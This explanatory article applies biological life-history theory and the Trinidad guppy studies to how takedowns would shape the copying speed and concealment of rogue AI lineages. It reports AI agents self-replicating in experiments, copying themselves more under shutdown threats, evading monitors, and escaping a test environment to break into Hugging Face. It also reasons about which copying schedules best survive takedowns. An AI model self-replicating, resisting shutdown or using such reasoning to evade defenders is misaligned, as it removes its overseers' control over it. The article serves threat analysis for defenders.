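# How takedowns would shape the copying speed and concealment of rogue AI lineages

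## What are rogue AI copies, and what would their life history be?

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acquires resources outside the control of its developer or any authorised operator. If such a system could copy itself onto other machines, and the copies could do the same, they would form a population with births and deaths. Defenders would try to raise the death rate. Cloud companies would close accounts, police would seize servers, and the owners of affected machines would remove the copies from them.

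Takedowns might favour rogue AIs that copy themselves quickly, those that copy slowly and stay hidden, or neither. Life-history theory in biology explains when organisms mature, how often they breed and how long they live. Many readers take from it the rule that heavy killing favours early and rapid reproduction. The usual example is the guppy, a small fish of Trinidad's streams that matures younger where its predators are more dangerous. Applied to AI, this rule would mean that takedowns leave behind the systems that copy themselves fastest. Defenders would need to respond quickly to a fast-copying population but search patiently for a hidden one.

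### Terms

The comparison between fish and software needs a few terms that mean the same thing for both, except "weights", which has no biological equivalent. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has the file containing them and a suitable computer can run the model.

| Term | Meaning | Example from biology | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | An AI system running and acquiring resources outside the control of its developer or any authorised operator | Feral pigs descended from escaped farm stock (a rough counterpart) | An agent on a server that its developer does not know about |
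| Copy | One running instance of a rogue AI that can set up further instances | One guppy | That agent, with the files and tools it needs to start another |
| Lineage | A copy and all its descendants, which share inherited weights, instructions or code | A bacterium and every cell descended from it | Agents on fifty servers that all trace back to one first server |
| Takedown | Any deliberate removal of copies by defenders | A campaign to trap the rats on an island | A hosting firm closes the account that pays for a copy |
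| Life history | The schedule by which an organism or copy matures, reproduces and dies | A Pacific salmon grows for years, spawns once and dies | A copy earns money for a week, starts two more, and runs until someone finds it |
| Pace of life | How early and how fast reproduction happens | A mouse breeds within weeks of birth, an elephant after many years | One copy starts another within the hour, a second waits three months |
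| Extrinsic mortality | Death from outside causes, in the strict sense at a rate that the individual's own traits do not change | A flood drowns every fish in a pool, whatever its size or colour | A provider closes all its free accounts on one date, whatever each was running |

Deaths are extrinsic in the strict sense only if a copy's own behaviour doesn't affect its odds of dying. A search that finds the busiest copies first is an outside cause of death, but the deaths it causes aren't strictly extrinsic, because how busy a copy is affects its odds. Much of the argument about guppies and about takedowns depends on this difference between deaths with an outside cause and strictly extrinsic deaths.

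### What AI systems can already do

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, described this worry early, in 2024, and called it the rogue replication threat model. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. That description covers both parts of a life history, since the agents use resources to reproduce and survive by evading shutdown. METR has since studied small rogue deployments inside AI companies. Wiblin, presenting METR's 2026 report on the subject, calls these a practical security issue for the companies. David Rein, who tested the defences from inside Anthropic, agreed, but found models "comically bad" at parts of the job, such as keeping secrets from the AI systems that monitored them.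 Such a deployment runs on the developer's own machines, so it is simpler to remove than copies on the open internet.

*RepliBench*, released in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, was the first broad measurement of models' ability to replicate. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, getting a copy running on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the new computers for long periods. The best model of the time scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten tries at each task, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. Models handled cloud providers' websites well, but they failed the identity checks that financial firms require and struggled to get past realistic protection of weights or to set up a lasting deployment. Because the benchmark tested each piece separately, it could rule out a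 model's ability to replicate but not confirm it.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether AI systems could make whole copies of themselves. They gave 32 systems access to a second device and told them to replicate. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The systems had full access to the second device from the start, so the experiment didn't test whether they could gain that access themselves, which is the part a defender would care about most.

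Models that can copy themselves also differ in how readily they do it. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models ordinary maintenance work, such as keeping an online service fast as demand rose, and counted how often an agent started more instances of itself than the job required. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to do so. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both always managed to copy themselves, but Qwen made surplus copies in every trial and Claude in none. The copies stayed inside a cluster that the operator had provided for the purpose, where adding instances is routine, so the result is evidence about restraint more than escape.

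In that study, when the instructions for the maintenance task included a threat of shutdown, surplus copying fell from 60% to 20% of trials for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 100% to 70% for Qwen3-32b, and it stayed at zero for two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that survival pressure can trigger aggressive copying, so the effect of a threat seems to depend on the setting. An agent's reaction to a threat also differs from selection, in which takedowns change which lineages remain.

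In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together. They gave AI agents a single instruction to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and leave a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it act. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered queries. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run only on their companies' servers, so agents using them installed a Qwen model instead.

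| Model | Copied | Successes, leaving out runs where the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 29 of 36 (81%) |
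| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures skill at setting up copies, and no Claude lineage could start that way. Refusals were common for some models. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs.

The copies could also copy themselves, which matters more for the population question. When the researchers launched copies of the largest Qwen model against new targets, 9% of runs succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B needed no human help after the first instruction and spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

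It is hard to say how far this carries over to the real internet, because each target had a single easy weakness and none of the defences that companies normally run, and the agents knew in advance which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside such tests is probably finding reachable, poorly protected servers with the right graphics processors.

Cheap gadgets are far more common than such servers, and Zhou and Freeman tested these gadgets for Anthropic in October (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two main experiments. In one, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran, though slowly. In the other, they placed a self-copying program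 on one of eight simulated devices. Of the models with public weights that they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger one, completed every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models completed single steps but could not complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would catch up by the end of 2026.

Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive whom Nolan quotes, objected that the testers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The objection is fair, and the researchers concede part of it. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that they call the results an upper bound because of the missing login and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

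The closest thing to a case outside the laboratory is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment in July 2026, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the company's servers. The agents had shared discoveries on a message board and coordinated their attacks. Hugging Face's account, relayed by the security vendor Conscia, is that the intruders reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and that the company found no sign that they had altered public models. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

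Some researchers reject the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay, says the agents did what their training had taught them to do and that the test environment was badly secured. But the agents' motives matter less to whether a population grows than whether they left behind copies that kept running and could make more. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts such events into types, using the Hugging Face attack as its running example. Of these types, breaking in and breaking out have both happened, while full escape remains hypothetical.

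No one appears to have publicly reported a self-sustaining rogue population by early December 2026. The latest explicit statements on this, from Sourbut and from Zhou and Freeman, date from October. The lack of reports is moderately reassuring, but it is better evidence against a large or noisy population than against a small, quiet one, which would generate few reports.

### The life cycle of a copy

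Like a parasite, a copy needs a host from the start of its life, and what can serve as one depends on what the copy consists of. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre graphics processors. At the other extreme, the essay *Personality self-replicators* describes agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that uses a language model running elsewhere. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one such agent from another, and the essay points out that free hosting accounts could run them.

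The next step is setting up the copy, the counterpart of birth. A usable test from Pan and colleagues is that the new system runs, does everything the original does, and can keep running without the original. Setup took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' experiments. An OpenClaw agent's text files upload in about a second, and the rest of the installation is short.

A new copy then needs time before it can make another, which corresponds to the age at maturity. The run across three continents produced three generations in 161 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for copies on household devices. Neither figure includes time spent earning money. A copy that had to pay for its own server and save up for the next would mature later, perhaps much later, but none of these experiments measured that delay.

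Running costs are to a rogue AI copy what food is to an organism. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour ($24 to $48 a day), and for the largest at $5 to $8 an hour. On a hijacked machine, the owner pays the bill and so has a reason to investigate. Money that a copy spends on starting another is no longer available for staying online. Organisms must likewise divide their energy between reproduction and survival, and life-history theory is largely about how they do so.

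The last step is removal. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists the ways a population of agents loses members: they use up their computing budget, lose access to resources, or are detected and shut down. Using up the budget is closer to starvation than to predation, and only deliberate removal counts as a takedown.

Several kinds of defender could carry one out, and they differ in reach:

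- Cloud and hosting firms can switch off the server under a copy, provided they notice it. *Personality self-replicators* warns that a well-behaved agent looks like any other small web application.
- Model providers can cut off copies that rely on their models. Pan and colleagues left commercial models out of their tests for this reason: if OpenAI shut down the server behind one of its models, the original and every copy would stop together. A copy that carries its own weights has no such supplier.
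- Payment companies can freeze the money that a copy lives on. This is easier with credit cards than with cryptocurrency.
- Owners can clean or rebuild their machines, as Hugging Face did.
- Police can seize servers and arrest the people behind them, as they have done with ordinary malware.

At first, the copies could multiply much faster than companies detect them. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days (240 hours) for a company to detect an intrusion, compared with about one hour for a new generation of copies. If every copy made one more each hour, a single copy would have more than a million descendants in 20 hours. Today's exposed servers are far too few for that, so the supply of hosts would probably limit growth long before time did.

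Crawley and Tanaka put births and deaths into one equation. Let *N* be the number of copies. In each interval of length τ every copy makes one attempt to add others. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds κ copies on average, and a fraction μ of the existing copies disappears. Then

τ · d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ),

and the population grows only if *q* is greater than μ/κ. Suppose a success adds one copy and defenders remove a tenth of all copies per interval. Attempts must then succeed more than 10% of the time. If defenders remove three tenths, the bar rises to 30%. It would be a mistake to put the Palisade success rates in for *q*, because those agents did not have to find their targets.

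The equation treats all copies as equally able to reproduce and equally likely to disappear, whatever their age. We can use it to work out whether a population grows, but not whether early or late copying does better, because that depends on how birth and death rates vary with age.

### Where the comparison is loose

A copy need not age as an animal does, because its weights are identical on day 400 and day 1. Its risk of removal may still rise with time as its environment changes, for example when credentials expire or owners update their machines. Life-history theory's treatment of senescence, the rise in death rate or fall in fertility with age, therefore applies poorly to copies. Its treatment of the timing of reproduction is more likely to apply.

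Death is also less final for AI copies, because someone, or another copy, can restore a copy from a backup after defenders have cleared every running instance. The closest parallel in nature is a plant whose seeds lie dormant in the soil after a fire. If a model's weights are public, they stay available for download however many copies defenders remove. A takedown can then destroy only what made the lineage distinctive, such as its instructions, notes and code. Notes can matter a good deal. Nolan reports that when small models in the Anthropic experiments left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Few animals can pass on experience so directly, though whether lineages would evolve as a result is a separate question.

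People may also release and maintain a rogue lineage. The experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use AI agents than about agents acting on their own. A lineage that a criminal releases onto other people's machines still counts as rogue, because the criminal is not an authorised operator. Unlike wild fish, such a lineage has someone who can rewrite it or release it again after every takedown.

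The hardest problem is deciding what counts as one individual. Suppose ten agents run on a single cloud account and the provider closes it. That is ten deaths if we count processes, one if we count accounts, and none if we count sets of weights and the file survives elsewhere. The choice changes the death rate, on which the whole theory depends. Individuals are also hard to count in the experiments. The 15 television boxes jointly held one model, so they made up a single individual. CleverHans, a research group's site, describes an experimental AI worm in which weak machines rely on captured machines with graphics processors to do their reasoning, so losing one strong machine could disable several weak ones.

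Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems, not machines, processes or calls to a provider's model. A controller and its internal helpers count as one system if they act as one, and a new system isn't counted until it can help add others. Here, a "copy" is a system counted this way. So closing the shared account removes ten copies if each agent could have set up another by itself, but one if they worked only as a team.

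## Why should a higher death rate favour earlier reproduction?

The classical argument is that an animal that will probably be dead by next year gains little from a body built to last or from putting off breeding until then. Biologists have therefore predicted that where death rates are high, animals should deteriorate faster with age (senescence) and start to breed younger (age at maturity). A given pattern of killing can change one without changing the other, though people often conflate them. Age at maturity matters more for rogue AI, because copies need not age as animals do.

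### Why late life counts for less

Peter Medawar (1952), in *An Unsolved Problem of Biology*, explained the basic point with a laboratory's stock of 1,000 test tubes. Accidents break 10% of them each month, regardless of age, and the steward buys 100 replacements. After some years the ages settle into a fixed pattern: 100 tubes are less than a month old, 90 are between one and two months, 81 between two and three, and so on. Old tubes are rare only because they have had more chances to break.

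Medawar then supposed that the tubes reproduce, each at a rate of 10% a month whatever its age, and that an inherited flaw makes any tube carrying it break at a fixed age. If that age is five years, the flaw hardly matters, because fewer than one tube in 500 lasts that long anyway. The flaw is serious if the age is one year, and catastrophic if it is one month. So natural selection acts only weakly against harm that comes late in life, even in a population where nothing ages.

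A small early gain can therefore outweigh a late disaster. Medawar compared the ordinary tubes with a second kind that reproduces at 11% a month but bursts at age two. The second kind increases slightly faster, because a bursting tube produces about 1.01 new tubes on average over its whole life, while an ordinary tube produces one. Only 8% of tubes would have survived to age two anyway, so bursting then loses slightly fewer births than the higher rate adds.

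Suppose instead that the laboratory is safer, so that 5% of tubes break each month and births fall to match, at 5% for the ordinary kind and 5.5% for the bursting kind. About 29% of tubes would then survive to age two. The bursting kind's lifetime output drops to about 0.78 new tubes per tube, while the ordinary kind still replaces itself exactly. Breeding faster and then bursting is therefore an advantage only in the more dangerous laboratory. This result depends heavily on the assumption that births fall in step with breakage, so that the stock stays level.

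### Williams's hypothesis

George Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, built a theory of ageing on the same foundation. Pleiotropy means that one gene has several effects, and Williams was interested in genes that help at one age and harm at another. He imagined a mutation that helps bones to calcify in a growing animal and later calcifies its arteries. To weigh such effects against each other, he multiplied them:

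*W* = (1 + *m*₁*p*₁)(1 + *m*₂*p*₂) …

*W* is the overall selective value of the gene, which spreads if *W* is above 1. Each *m* is the size of one effect, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm. Each *p* is the share of the individual's expected reproduction that the effect influences. An effect on survival before maturity has a *p* of 1, because all of the animal's reproduction is still ahead. Late in life, *p* is small. For example, a gene might have a 2% benefit before maturity and a 20% harm at an age when only 5% of expected reproduction remains. Its *W* is 1.02 × 0.99 (the harm is 20% of 5%, or 1%), which is about 1.01. The gene therefore spreads, even though an animal that lives long enough suffers a harm ten times as large as the benefit.

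A higher adult death rate makes *p* fall faster with age, so harm late in life reduces fitness less. Williams therefore expected to find "high adult death rates with high rates of senescence", and low death rates with slow senescence. Biologists now call this Williams's hypothesis.

He supported the prediction by comparing species. Birds, which can fly away from danger, live longer than mammals of similar size. Among 45 bird species with reliable records of maximum age (excluding perching birds), only the ostrich and the emu could not fly. Both were among the four with the shortest lives, although large animals usually live longer than small ones. Fairly small tortoises, protected by their shells, can live twice as long as alligators. These comparisons are suggestive, but two flightless birds are a small sample, and they differ from the other species in much besides flight. Half a century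 later, Paul Williams, Day and colleagues (2006), in *The shaping of senescence in the wild*, judged the evidence mixed, and theorists dispute whether the prediction follows from the theory.

Williams's 1957 theory of senescence requires a body that the parent does not pass on to its offspring. Single-celled organisms that reproduce by dividing have no such body, and Williams expected no senescence in their clones. A rogue AI that passes on its complete files is closer to them than to a guppy, so his theory gives little reason to expect its copies to evolve to deteriorate.

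The second limit, on Williams's account, is that deaths before maturity do not affect senescence. Large fish lose enormous numbers of their young, yet individuals can live long in captivity. His *p* explains this, because early deaths reduce the number of animals that reach adulthood but do not change how an adult's remaining reproduction is spread over its later years.

Williams dealt with fast development separately. He argued that senescence can begin once an animal matures, so animals that mature early should also age early. This argument links two traits and does not directly involve the death rate. Combining it with Williams's hypothesis gives the much broader claim that heavy mortality speeds up the whole pace of life, but the 1957 argument alone is not enough to support that claim.

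Williams came closest to addressing the timing of reproduction when he discussed animals that breed once and die. If many adults die between their first and second breeding seasons, the second season produces few of the offspring. Selection against deterioration between the two seasons then weakens, and still fewer animals survive to breed again. Eventually a gene that gives a slight advantage in the first season can spread even if it prevents a second. Williams saw a possible halfway stage in the steelhead trout of the Pacific coast, which can spawn twice but seldom does. In one spawning population, first-time spawners outnumbered all others five to one.

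### The cost of reproduction

Marty and colleagues describe the advantages of maturing early and of maturing late in *Evolving maturation reaction norms*. Maturing early improves the chance of surviving to reproduce, lengthens the reproductive life and shortens the generation time, while maturing late increases the number of offspring. If fish lost nothing by breeding young, they would all do it, so biologists have to identify a disadvantage of breeding young to explain delay.

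Gadgil and Bossert (1970), in *Life historical consequences of natural selection*, built their model around this cost. They defined reproductive effort as the share of an organism's resources that goes to reproduction at a given age. More effort brings more offspring now, which they treated as a profit, but it leaves less for survival and growth and so reduces later offspring, which they treated as a cost. Selection should favour the schedule of effort across all ages that gives the highest overall fitness.

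*A Primer of Life Histories* (Hutchings, 2021) gives a simulated example of an animal that keeps growing throughout its life. If it matures at age two, it produces 100 offspring that year and 800 at age five. If it instead puts all its energy into growth until it matures at five, it produces 4,000 that year. Delaying reproduction therefore yields many more offspring, but only if the animal survives to age five.

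A rogue AI copy could likewise save its first earnings to set up several copies later instead of one now. Saving helps only if the copy survives long enough to spend the money. If the hosting firm is likely to close the copy's account next month, the copy will probably lose its server before it can carry out the plan.

Gadgil and Bossert therefore predict that if conditions worsen at every stage after a certain age, organisms that breed only once should do so younger, and organisms that breed repeatedly should put more effort into reproduction before that age. Neither result requires the body to decay, so this version of the argument applies to software better than Williams's does.

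According to Schaffer's *Selection for Optimal Life Histories* (1974), a single all-out reproductive effort followed by death will usually evolve if each additional unit of effort brings a larger return than the last. Sometimes two schedules are stable, each better than any similar schedule, and the population's starting point determines which one evolves. Related species in similar surroundings can then end up with very different life histories by historical accident. A moderate rise in the death rate might likewise leave a population on its old schedule, even when another would now do better.

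### The Euler–Lotka equation

To compare schedules we need to know how fast each one makes a population grow. Lifetime output is not enough, because offspring that arrive early can start reproducing while a slower competitor is still waiting. The standard tool is the Euler–Lotka equation, which biologists name after the mathematicians Leonhard Euler and Alfred Lotka:

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ · *l*ₓ · *b*ₓ

- *x* is age, in whatever time step suits the case (years for a bird, perhaps days for a copy).
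- *l*ₓ is the probability that a newborn individual survives to age *x*.
- *b*ₓ is the number of offspring that an individual produces at age *x*.
- λ is the growth factor, the number by which the type multiplies in one time step.
- Σ means that we add up the terms for all ages.

Many books write e⁻ʳˣ in place of λ⁻ˣ, where *r* is the natural logarithm of λ.

Hutchings derives the equation by counting newborns. Of the newborns from *x* steps ago, a fraction *l*ₓ survived to age *x*, and each survivor now has *b*ₓ offspring. If the type multiplies by λ in every step, the number of newborns *x* steps ago was today's number divided by λˣ. The offspring of parents of all ages must add up to today's newborns, and dividing both sides by that number leaves 1 on the left. In most cases, one can only find λ by trying different values until the sum comes to 1.

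Like an interest rate, the factor λ⁻ˣ makes later births worth less in a growing population. Hutchings's life table for the black-capped chickadee, a small North American bird, shows how strong the effect can be. In the table, 190 of every 1,000 newborns reach age one, 20 reach age six, and every adult has six young a year. Expected lifetime output is 3.24 young, and λ is about 1.84. Births at age one make up 35% of that output but 62% of the Euler–Lotka sum.

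The same table quantifies Medawar's argument, which William Hamilton formalised in 1966. A small proportional improvement in survival at a given age raises every later term in the sum. For a chickadee, better survival in the first year affects the whole sum, while better survival between ages one and two affects 38% of it, and between ages four and five only about 1%. However, no real population keeps growing by 84% a year, and late births lose less of their value when growth is slower.

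### An early copier and a late copier

The comparison can be solved by hand for two imaginary rogue AIs. The early copier makes 4 copies at age 1 and stops. The late copier waits, perhaps to save money or find better machines, then makes 12 copies at age 2 and stops. Both have the life cycle of organisms that breed once and die. *Optimal Semelparity* (Vaupel, Missov and Metcalf, 2013) gives formulas for the best age for such organisms to reproduce.

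Let *s*₁ be the probability of surviving from birth to age 1, and *s*₂ the probability of surviving from age 1 to age 2. Each type reproduces at only one age, so the sum in the Euler–Lotka equation has a single term. For the early copier, the equation is 1 = 4*s*₁/λ, so λ = 4*s*₁. For the late copier, it is 1 = 12*s*₁*s*₂/λ², so λ = √(12*s*₁*s*₂). The square root appears because the late lineage takes two time steps to multiply once.

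| Survival to age 1 (*s*₁) | Survival from age 1 to 2 (*s*₂) | Early copier's λ | Late copier's λ | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.00 | 2.32 | late |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.73 | early |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.90 | early |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.47 | late |

The first two rows differ only in survival at the later age. Waiting to copy gives faster growth when 90% of one-step-old copies survive another step, but not when defenders remove half of them. The early copier's growth is 2.00 in both rows because it has finished copying before the extra takedowns begin.

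The late copier leaves more copies over its lifetime even when its lineage grows more slowly. In the second row, it leaves 3 copies on average, compared with 2 for the early copier. But the early lineage doubles twice in the time the late one takes to triple, so it grows to four times its original size.

The last two rows hold later survival at 0.6 and cut survival to age 1 from 0.5 to 0.3. Both types do worse, but the early copier is affected more and loses its lead. In any two time steps, heavy losses among the newest copies hit an early lineage twice and a late lineage only once, because the early lineage has to bring two generations through the first step.

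The two growth factors are equal when *s*₂ is 4/3 of *s*₁, and the late copier wins when *s*₂ is higher. If *s*₁ is 0.5, survival in the second step has to exceed about 0.67. The 4/3 depends on the numbers of copies in the example, and a late copier that made 20 copies could win with a much lower *s*₂.

### Killing the old and killing the young

The pattern holds well beyond two types. *r- and K-Selection Revisited* (Reznick, Bryant and Bashey, 2002) brings together the predictions of several models, including those of Gadgil and Bossert, Law (1979) and Charlesworth (1980). In populations growing without crowding, extra deaths among older individuals favour earlier maturity and greater reproductive effort, extra deaths among the young favour the opposite, and extra deaths spread evenly over all ages have neither effect.

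The claim about the young is the less intuitive half, and Hutchings's simulated animal provides a fuller test of it. The animal can mature at age two, three, four or five and lives to six at most. Breeding cuts its chance of surviving the next year from 50% to 20%. Hutchings then adds deaths in the first two years, which every animal must survive before it can breed, whichever schedule it follows. Converted to growth factors, the results are:

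| Age at maturity | No extra deaths | Survival halved in each of the first two years | Survival cut by 70% in each of the first two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.63 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 1.04 |

The best age at maturity rises from three to five, and ages three and four do almost equally well in the middle column. Under the heaviest killing, animals that mature at two or three can no longer replace themselves. These early deaths raise the best age at maturity by two years, although on Williams's account they should have no effect on how fast adults age.

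"Young" here refers to age in years, not to immaturity. Hutchings concludes that the lower the survival of juveniles compared with that of adults, the later the best age at maturity. That works in his example because the extra deaths come before any of the animals breed. Deaths before maturity favour delay if they fall at an age that every type must pass through before reproducing, but they favour earlier reproduction if they fall during the late copier's extra wait, between ages 1 and 2.

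Takedowns could favour either faster or slower copying. An identity check when an account opens, like those that stopped models in the AI Security Institute's tests, would catch new copies of every lineage. It would most affect the lineages that open accounts most often, so it should favour slower copying. A monthly sweep of long-running servers would miss any copy that had already reproduced and catch those still saving up to reproduce, which should favour faster copying.

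On the classical argument, takedowns would favour fast copiers if they mainly removed older copies. The median time to detect an intrusion is 10 days, far longer than the Palisade copies' one-hour generations, but a median is weak evidence of how the risk changes with age. A constant 7% chance of detection each day, for new and old copies alike, would also produce a median of about 10 days.

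## What did the guppy experiments in Trinidad find?

Waterfalls separate the fish communities in the streams of Trinidad's Northern Range mountains. Below the falls, guppies live with several larger species that eat them, such as the pike cichlid. Guppies get past the falls, but few of these predators do. Above the falls, the only other fish is usually a killifish, *Rivulus hartii*, which occasionally eats guppies, mostly small ones. Biologists call the lower stretches high-predation sites and the upper stretches low-predation sites.

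The same contrast recurs in many rivers, so biologists can check whether a difference between two populations is a local accident. Genetic studies cited in *Population Regulation and Density-Dependent Demography in the Trinidadian Guppy* (Travis, Bassar and colleagues, 2023) suggest that guppies colonised the upper reaches of different river systems independently. On the northern slope of the mountains, almost all the predators are different species, yet Reznick and colleagues report the same split in guppy life histories there.

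David Reznick, the biologist who did most of this work, told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Reznick et al. 1990*, that it began with a 1977 talk by John Endler on how predators had shaped the colours of male guppies. Reznick inferred that the predators must be killing adults. Pike cichlids are better at catching adult guppies, while killifish can catch only young ones. The two kinds of site therefore seemed to match the two conditions in the classical prediction, that deaths among adults favour early maturity and deaths among the young favour late maturity.

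### How the fish differ

High-predation guppies mature younger and smaller, and they give birth more often. Guppies bear live young, so biologists can measure a female's reproductive effort as the share of her dry weight that consists of developing offspring. Reznick, Butler and Rodd (2001), in *Life-History Evolution in Guppies. VII*, measured it in wild females from nine sites, along with the number and weight of the young:

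| | High-predation females | Low-predation females |
|---|---|---|
| Developing young as a share of dry weight | 16.4% | 13.8% |
| Young per litter, for females of equal size | 7.24 | 3.92 |
| Dry weight of each offspring | 1.01 mg | 1.66 mg |

The high-predation litter has nearly twice as many young but weighs only about 12% more in total. High-predation mothers produce more young mainly by making each one smaller.

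*Density-dependent dispersal and habitat use in size-structured populations* (De Bona, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that male guppies in low-predation streams mature at 57 to 59 days, when they are 14 to 17 millimetres long, and females at 80 to 83 days, when they are 20 to 23 millimetres long. Laboratory comparisons show that the differences between high- and low-predation fish are at least partly inherited.

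### Moving guppies to safer water

In 1976 Endler moved guppies from a high-predation stretch of the Aripo River into a tributary that had no guppies or large predators. Reznick, Heather Bryga and Endler published the result in *Nature* in 1990. It made the front page of the *New York Times* because few biologists had expected to watch evolution happen within a career. Reznick told Sridhar that when he proposed experiments of this kind in 1980, colleagues said, "we hope you live long enough to see something happen."

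To test whether the difference in age at maturity was inherited, Reznick measured the grandchildren of wild females from both sites. A guppy's age at maturity depends partly on how much it eats and may also depend on its mother's condition, so the wild tributary fish could have matured later without any genetic change. He kept each wild female alone in a tank, where she could go on producing litters from stored sperm. He raised the young, separated the sexes before they could mate, and then crossed fish from different families. The grandchildren all grew up in the same conditions, two generations away from the streams, so any difference that remained was very probably inherited.

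After 11 years, both male and female guppies in the tributary matured later and at a larger size than guppies from the original site. They had come to resemble guppies from natural low-predation sites. In a second transplant, which Reznick started on the El Cedro River in 1981, the males had changed after four years but the females had not.

The *Nature* paper counts the 11 years as 30 to 60 generations, which is probably too many. *Predator-induced Contemporary Evolution, Phenotypic Plasticity, and the Evolution of Reaction Norms* (2017) counts nine years of a similar transplant as 13 to 27 generations. At that rate, 11 years would be about 16 to 33 generations, so the fish evolved quickly on either estimate.

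Both transplants moved guppies to streams where predators killed fewer of them, so they show what happens when killing decreases. Takedowns would increase killing, and a population may not adapt to heavier killing as smoothly as it adapts to lighter killing. The new streams were also smaller and shadier and had no guppies before the transplants, and these differences later became central to the dispute over what the experiments mean.

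### Extra deaths at every size

Reznick next tested the underlying assumption that guppies living with predators die faster. His group chose seven high-predation and seven low-predation pools and netted every guppy in them. They marked most of the fish with a dot of acrylic paint to record each one's size, returned them to the pool, and netted the pool again 12 days later. On average, fewer than 5% of marked fish left a pool in that time, so a missing fish had usually died. J.D. Lebreton, a founder of the modern statistics for such studies, objected at a conference that nobody could catch every fish. Reznick delayed publication to run extra experiments, which showed that his group had caught nearly all of them.

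Predators greatly raised the guppies' death rate. Over 30 days, 57% of adult females survived at high-predation sites, compared with 78% at low-predation sites. For males, the figures were 25% and 54%. If those rates held for two months, about 6% of males would be left at high-predation sites and 29% at low-predation sites.

But in *Life-history evolution in guppies (Poecilia reticulata) 6*, Reznick, Butler and colleagues (1996) found that the extra deaths were spread evenly over all size classes, from newborns to the largest females, rather than falling mainly on adults. This was a problem for the classical theory, under which an equal increase in deaths at every age does not change the best age at maturity. Reznick told Sridhar that the result upset him at first, until he reminded himself that he had already seen the guppies evolve. The explanation therefore had to be wrong or incomplete.

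The 1996 paper offered a way to keep the original explanation. Guppies of the same size are not necessarily the same age, and high-predation guppies grow faster and mature sooner. Their daily death rate is higher while they are young, but they reach maturity in fewer days. If one fish faces a 4% daily risk of death for 50 days and another faces a 3.3% daily risk for 60 days, both have about a 13% chance of reaching maturity. The researchers found that guppies in the two kinds of stream had very similar chances of surviving to their first litter, while adults died much faster at the high-predation sites. The extra deaths therefore fell on adults when counted by stage of life instead of size.

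This argument is only partly convincing. High-predation guppies spend less time as juveniles partly because they mature early, and their early maturity is what needs explaining. Their faster growth is a better starting point, since it does not seem to be inherited. Guppies from both kinds of site grow at similar rates in the laboratory when they get the same food, so the wild fish probably grow at different rates because they eat different amounts.

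### Safer streams, hungrier fish

The streams with predators are more productive. In the 2001 study, Reznick and colleagues measured the growth of algae and other small organisms on tiles that they left in the water for three weeks. Gross production was 352 milligrams of carbon per square metre per day at high-predation sites and 152 at low-predation sites. The main reason is probably that high-predation streams get more light, since they tend to be wider, with larger gaps in the forest canopy. The researchers deliberately picked streams of similar size, so randomly chosen streams would probably have differed more. *avian predation mediates size specific survival* (2018) puts the problem more strongly, stating that predation risk "fully covaries with resource availability" because the predators live only in larger, more productive streams.

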